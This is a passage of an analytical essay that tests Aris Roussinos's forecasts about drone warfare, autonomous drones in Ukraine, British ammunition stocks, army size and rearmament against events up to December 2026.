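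The only source for the claim is a man who makes drones for a living. Nobody saw the attack, and the area was heavily contested, so something else could have killed the two soldiers. Ukraine's military did not answer New Scientist's questions, and officials maintain that a human always makes the final decision.

The test also bears on Roussinos's "weapon system", because a drone that cuts its link sends back no footage to share. Small Wars Journal treats this as a legal problem, since without video or operator logs it is hard to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible for it. If such drones became common, more of the killing would go unfilmed, and even people who dislike the clips might want them as evidence.

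The second report has better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. After examining this wreck and several others, Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russia was letting software choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) says the investigators found no antenna, only a small Nvidia computer of the kind sold to hobbyists. Its software had learned to recognise propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop.

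The drone's missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer it or call it off. How much the software decided is less clear. People in Russia chose the petrol station, and the software selected which object there to hit. Because no human chose that object, the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though its choice was narrow. It missed the object and killed three people who were not its target. The case shows that Russia is prepared to use such weapons in a city, but provides little evidence of how well they work.

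### Will machines replace soldiers?

Kingston, who works in the technology industry, thinks they will. Jamming and bad weather hamper piloted drones, and the pilots are targets, so armies have good reason to buy weapons that need neither a link nor a pilot. Once one side has machines that react faster than people, the other has to follow. Ukraine has a further motive because it has fewer people than Russia. Kingston also expects governments that no longer need mass armies to have less reason to listen to the citizens who used to fill them.

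Roussinos says Ukraine ordered 10,000 "fully autonomous" drones in 2024, but that label contradicts Kyiv's stated policy and may well refer to guidance software. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on that order. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that the same incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

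The first argument against this view is that the machines require a lot of human work. In one workshop, Suspilne met an engineer, call sign "Moderator", who solders fuses, checks every wire and teaches crews to clean the optical connectors, because a speck of dirt can make them lose the video or control of the drone. Crews ring him at five in the morning when something won't fly. Automation lets the pilot of a heavy Nemesis drone sit far from the kill zone, but its loaders still have to drive in, strap on the cargo and change the batteries.

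Fedirko regards the drones as a response to scarcity, because Ukraine was short of shells and young men, and a £200 consumer drone with a grenade attached partly made up for the lack of both. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the drone war as a preview of high-tech combat, as *The first algorithmic war* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) does when it claims that algorithms have changed conflict more than anything since 1945. Drones can thin out a front line, but they do not relieve the shortage of people behind it.

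Fedirko describes the present war better than Kingston, though Kingston may be right about where warfare is heading, and the events of 2026 help his case. Machines have taken over particular tasks, especially carrying supplies, but there is little sign that either army needs fewer people as a result. In his 2021 essay, Roussinos suggested that states used to fighting through proxies might have to go back to "wars of citizen soldiers" against an equal opponent. Russia invaded eleven months later, and Ukraine still relies on what Fedirko calls a coercive draft, despite using robots.

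## Attrition, industrial capacity and Britain's readiness for war

A country fighting a war like Ukraine's has to keep replacing soldiers, weapons and ammunition. In 2024 and 2025 Roussinos argued that Britain could not do this and that Ukraine was running out of time.

### The report of February 2024

Roussinos (2024) starts from General Sanders's warning that Russia often begins wars badly but has the depth to lose battles, rebuild and still win. Roussinos thought this was now happening in Ukraine. Putin had committed a much larger economy and population to the war. Ukraine depended on American supplies, which had stopped, and on European factories, which after two years still made too few munitions for Ukraine, let alone for NATO's own stocks.

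Roussinos explains how Britain could end up fighting. He reports an "unspoken assumption in military circles" that Ukraine would lose in 2025 or 2026, after which Putin would attack NATO's eastern frontier while the Americans were busy with China. He takes the timing from Justin Bronk, a RUSI analyst, who told the Defence Committee that Britain's "window of vulnerability" would probably last from late 2026 to the end of 2028, when China's navy would outmatch American forces in the Pacific. Roussinos gives no probabilities, but if Ukraine's defeat, a Pacific war and a Russian attack each had an even chance once the one before had happened, the chance of all three would be one in eight. That would justify preparing for such a war even though it would be unlikely.

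The British Army shrank from 109,600 troops in 2000 to 80,500 in 2022 and 76,950 when Roussinos wrote, a fall of 30% since 2000. It was on course for 73,000. Its equipment was old and the replacements were late. The first 18 upgraded Challenger 3 tanks were due in November 2027 and the full 148 in December 2030. Ben Barry, a retired brigadier, had told MPs that the division Britain would send to eastern Europe had 30% of the tanks of a Russian tank division and 15% of its self-propelled artillery. He made that comparison to an inquiry that reported in 2021, and Roussinos doesn't adjust it for the tanks Russia had lost since.

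He also blames gifts to Ukraine, and quotes Jack Watling of RUSI on anti-tank missile stocks so depleted that British units were "toothless". *Rearming the British Army*, the RUSI paper he quotes, calls the case for giving Ukraine rocket launchers "sound" in the next paragraph, because Ukraine was wearing down the Russian army. Roussinos leaves this out, although he accepts the reasoning behind it when he writes that Russia cannot widen the war while Ukraine keeps fighting. Donating missiles reduces Britain's stockpile, but those missiles may also destroy vehicles that Britain would otherwise have had to face.

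Roussinos ends with three choices for Britain. It can go to war with the army it has and lose. It can rebuild the army in a few years at vast cost; one plan he cites, for 90,000 troops in eight brigades, needed an extra £10 billion a year, more than Britain paid for both its aircraft carriers. Or it can tell its allies in good time that the army will not be ready this decade, and contribute aircraft and ships instead. He leans towards the third, because the air force and navy are better resourced and a weak British force would attract Russian fire and burden its allies.

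Roussinos's own report contains a good objection to this plan. NATO relies on the United States to destroy Russian anti-aircraft missiles, so Britain could not expect to control the air if the Americans were in the Pacific. The Air Force would need American help as much as the Army would. Roussinos also doesn't say what the Navy would do in a land war. The plan makes most sense if Poland, Finland and the Baltic states can hold the ground themselves. He does list these allies, though one reader complained that he left them until almost the end. He mentions drones only once, in a list of things to buy, which is odd because he warned in 2020 that they might wreck an armoured force.

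### Eight days of ammunition

Roussinos writes that, according to a recent study based on artillery fire in Ukraine, the British Army would run out of munitions after eight days. He seems to have combined two separate findings.

The eight-day figure comes from a war game with American, British and French forces. Alex Vershinin writes in RUSI's *The Return of Industrial Warfare* that the British exhausted their national stocks of critical ammunition after eight days. An article in The Critic adds that the troops were from the Army's 3rd Division and that the simulated battle took place in Texas. Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, has publicly confirmed the result, according to The Reset's *Eight Days*, which appeared on Tugendhat's website in 2026. Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff did not deny it but said in reply that planners calculate stockpiles from assumptions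 about rates of fire and the length of the war.

In a different study, based on Ukraine, RUSI estimated in November 2022 that British ammunition stocks might last a week at Ukrainian rates of fire, the Financial Times' *Military briefing* reported. The Washington Post's *We can win a battle of production lines with Russia* (2022) quoted the study's finding that Russia, at the height of the fighting in the Donbas, used more ammunition in two days than Britain had in stock.

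Both estimates divide a stock by daily use. Britain does not publish the stock, but multiplying daily use by the number of days the stock would last gives its implied size. Shephard Media's *Low artillery ammunition stockpiles threaten British Army readiness* cites press estimates from mid-2022 that Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 6,000 shells a day and Russia 50,000. A week at the Ukrainian rate would take 35,000 to 42,000 shells. The table uses an assumed figure of 40,000.

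| Rate of fire | Shells a day | Days until 40,000 run out |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, mid-2022 (press estimate) | 5,500 | 7.3 |
| Russia, 2022 (Vershinin's estimate) | 7,176 | 5.6 |
| Russia, at points in 2023 and 2024 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Russia, mid-2022 (press estimate) | 50,000 | 0.8 |

Watling said in June 2022 that British shells would last two days at the Russian rate. Britain had 40,000 in stock, which implies that Russia was firing about 20,000 a day, well below the press estimate and nearly three times Vershinin's. Vershinin's method is easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on his assumptions. He took the Russian defence ministry's own count of fire missions, attributed 390 a day to guns, assumed that each mission involved four guns firing four rounds each, and added 15% for waste. If each gun fired ten rounds per mission, his total would rise to almost 18,000 a day.

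If factories keep making shells, the number of days a stockpile lasts is its size divided by the gap between daily use and daily output. To fight for six months at Ukraine's rate, an army with 40,000 shells would need factories making nearly 5,300 a day. A bigger stockpile gives factories more time to start up, but an army can't sustain a long war without their output. Vershinin calculated that the shells the United States planned to buy in 2022 would last ten days to two weeks in Ukraine.

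The eight-day figure is a reasonable warning but a poor forecast, because Ukraine had hundreds of thousands of soldiers on a long front, whereas Britain would send a division, which would not fire at the same rate.

### From compromise to "Ukraine has lost the war"

Roussinos was less gloomy about Ukraine in 2023. Writing in UnHerd during that year's counteroffensive, he called a strategy of attrition in which Ukraine did the attacking "a risky gamble", given Russia's size, and noted that cheap FPV drones were now killing Ukrainian soldiers too. He saw no reason for Russia to negotiate, but he thought the Biden administration was right to support Ukraine until it could bargain from strength. In a later passage quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Proposing the Unacceptable*, he asked both Washington and Kyiv to compromise, Washington by sending more aid over a longer period and Kyiv by lowering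 its aims.

Roussinos had given up on that bargain by February 2025, when he responded to Keir Starmer's offer of British troops to police a ceasefire (Roussinos 2025). He wrote that the war was one of "industrial capacity and manpower", and that Britain lacked both. In his view, the Army would need three to five years to prepare even for this one task, and would have to withdraw from Estonia to do it. Without American support, he argued, the troops would be a tripwire "that summons no response". A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack and deters one only because killing its soldiers would bring in a stronger power.

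Roussinos also doubted that Britain could raise a larger army. He argued that mass mobilisation works only in a society that has built a common identity over decades or centuries, and that British leaders had eroded Britain's in a single generation. The Army recruits heavily in the northern English cities that had seen riots the summer before, and he thought resistance would defeat conscription, as it did in Ireland in 1918.

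This is plausible for a distant war that voters had not chosen. It is less convincing for an attack on Britain or its troops, which might change opinion quickly. Ukraine has also kept an army in the field for nearly five years, even though many men try to avoid the draft. A small test is under way. *Britain isn’t ready for the war its leaders want* (Jeffrey, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence has written to about 100,000 reservists to ask about their skills and invite them to volunteer for training, the first such letters since the Cold War.

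Roussinos writes that Ukraine "has lost the war" because its "American patron has lost interest", and he expected a slow collapse to become "a sudden hard peace". This claim has a narrower basis than the rest of the essay, because it depends on a prediction of what Washington would do and has little to do with manpower or industrial capacity.

In January 2026 Roussinos wrote about the war as unfinished. He now thought Trump had "no real urgency" to end it, because Europe's fear of Russia gave Washington leverage over its allies. He still called the proposed British deployment a weak tripwire. In 2024 he had worried that the United States would be too busy to defend Europe. Now Trump was demanding Greenland, and European troops were guarding territory against the United States. Roussinos wanted Britain to rethink its Ukraine strategy, join France and Italy in talking directly to Russia and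 put home defence first. He did not repeat that Ukraine had lost, or explain why the hard peace had not come.

Roussinos (2023) had already complained about Britain's dependence on Washington, describing the country as sliding from near-peer ally of the United States to "more or less open vassalage" and criticising a proposal to turn the Army into special forces at America's disposal.

### Cheap drones and industrial mass

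Just over three months after Roussinos declared the war lost, Ukraine carried out Operation Spider's Web. Its agents smuggled more than 100 FPV drones into Russia in containers disguised as sheds, trucked them to sites near four air bases, one of them in Siberia, and opened the roofs by remote control. Patrikarakos (2025) puts the damage at $7 billion. Even at $10,000 each, 100 drones would have cost $1 million, or one seven-thousandth of the damage, though this leaves out the smuggling and 18 months of planning.

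Patrikarakos saw the raid as a sign that who can wage war is changing. Gunpowder made war more expensive, so rulers needed bigger tax systems and more central control. He argues that drones reverse this, because a poor country can spend thousands of dollars on a weapon that destroys equipment that only rich countries can afford. Ukraine had asked for more American air defences and been refused, so it hit the bombers on the ground.

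He qualifies the claim heavily, saying that Russia can copy the method with more money, that the raid had yielded "nothing tangible" in negotiations, and that manpower and an industrial base remain "crucial to victory". He agrees with Roussinos on the last point, but they differ over how much a weaker country can do before its resources run out.

Spider's Web is not very good evidence on that question, because it used few drones and depended on surprise, which is hard to repeat. A pilot told Suspilne about 350 Russian FPVs over ten kilometres of highway in one day, more than three times as many as Spider's Web used. At that rate, Russia would use about 128,000 drones a year on that road alone. At $400 each they would cost $51 million, which is cheap for an army, but they would still require production lines, trained crews and a steady supply of parts. Jamming and misses increase the number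 needed.

This suggests that drones are a new form of industrial mass. They are easier to start making than shells, partly because drone makers can use parts that hobbyists and photographers buy in peacetime. Vershinin describes a similar effect with ammunition in his essay for RUSI. He writes that shell factories close in peacetime because the army is their only customer, but American makers of small-arms ammunition survive because civilians buy it too. Drone makers have less of this advantage with specialised military parts such as warheads.

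Drones have not removed the need for older weapons either. Vershinin noted in 2022 that drones helped crews hit targets with unguided shells, yet ammunition use was still enormous. This is close to the view of the RUSI analyst who attributed Ukraine's better results in 2026 mainly to coordination between drones, infantry and artillery. On that view, Ukraine needs both drones and shells, and an army that bought only drones would be weak in fog or against good jamming.

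The best evidence for Patrikarakos's view is that Ukraine fought on for another year and a half after the raid despite unreliable American support, which Roussinos had thought impossible. Drones partly explain this, though Ukraine still depended on foreign money and the draft.

### British rearmament since 2025

In the British government's Strategic Defence Review, published in mid-2025, the defence secretary, John Healey, wrote that technology was changing how countries fight. Patrikarakos replied that the Army needed "action not words". At a RUSI conference that year, General Sir Roly Walker, Sanders's successor, presented a plan known as 20-40-40. According to RUSI's *The Long War*, 20% of the force, including tanks, air defences and people, should be made to survive. Another 40% would be equipment the Army would like to keep but could accept losing, and the last 40% would be consumables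 such as FPV drones.

The plan reflects much of what the war in Ukraine has shown about losses. It also makes the Army more dependent on factories, because a force designed to use up two-fifths of its equipment has to keep buying more. The same article warns that governments prefer impressive new weapons to reserves, deep stockpiles and plans for mobilising industry. The Australian Army Research Centre says technology has made up "on paper" for the British Army's reduction in size.

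Money is the main obstacle. The Reset reports a £6 billion commitment to munitions, with "always on" production lines. That is a large increase on the existing contract with BAE Systems, which RUSI's *Implications of the Ukraine War for UK Munitions Supply Arrangements* values at £2.4 billion over 15 years, or £160 million a year for 39 kinds of munition. But the head of the Air Force told Parliament in January 2026 that nobody had properly costed the review, while the prime minister maintained that it was fully funded. Inflation, housing and nuclear weapons had absorbed most of the new money, leaving little for conventional forces. Tugendhat is an opposition politician with an interest in making the government look bad, but he takes these points from officials and the Financial Times.

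The gap is clearest in artillery. In 2024 Roussinos had praised the purchase of 14 Archer guns, to replace those sent to Ukraine, as proof that rapid buying "could swiftly bring results". Two years later the Army still had only those 14. Watling said in The Times' *Is the UK ready for war?* (2026) that one division should have 72 and that Britain's NATO commitment required 216. To match Ukraine's rate of fire in 2022, each of the 14 guns would have to fire about 390 shells a day. The Army had also shrunk to about 70,000, below the 73,000 that Roussinos had predicted. In The Independent's *British army so depleted it could only ‘seize a small market town’* (2026), a researcher compared Ukraine's 10,000 killed and wounded in defending Bakhmut to almost the whole of Britain's infantry.

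The number of drones the Army has received is less clear. British companies can evidently build useful ones, since Ukraine was using British drones against targets in Russia by August 2026, but drones sent to Ukraine do not add to Britain's own stocks.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Roussinos has been right about the British Army, which is smaller than when he wrote and still short of guns, but so far wrong about Ukraine. Russia's autumn 2026 offensive had not broken through by the start of December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026), although Putin had said in October that Russia would take the rest of the Donbas in much less than a year and a half. Further north, a Ukrainian offensive had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months.

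Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it 80 to 95% likely that the Russian offensive in the Donbas had culminated, meaning the attackers no longer had the strength to continue it. Russia had lost ground on balance for the sixth reporting period in a row. But Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November, and Russia captured some ground north of Kharkiv. Russia also still had plenty of weapons to use against cities. Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, reported heavier strikes on Kyiv, including three successive daytime attacks.

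In 2024 Roussinos wrote that defeating Russia meant inflicting such heavy losses on its advance that Putin would prefer to negotiate a freeze. The advance has stalled with heavy losses, and Trump's administration is brokering talks, but Putin's October statement suggests that he did not yet prefer a freeze. Ukraine has therefore not met Roussinos's test, though it is much closer than his claim that it "has lost the war" implied. A defender of Roussinos could say that he was early, because Russia is still the larger country and exhaustion could yet force Ukraine to accept bad terms.

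Bronk's danger period has only just begun, and the war with China that it depends on has not happened. The United States has fought Iran instead, and used more than 11,000 munitions in the first 16 days, about 690 a day, according to RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*. Empty American stockpiles could leave Europe short of help even without a Pacific war. Russia has not had the pause it would need to rebuild its army, because Ukraine is still fighting. A ceasefire this winter would give Russia that pause with about two years of the danger period left, and most of Britain's new tanks are not due until the end of the decade.
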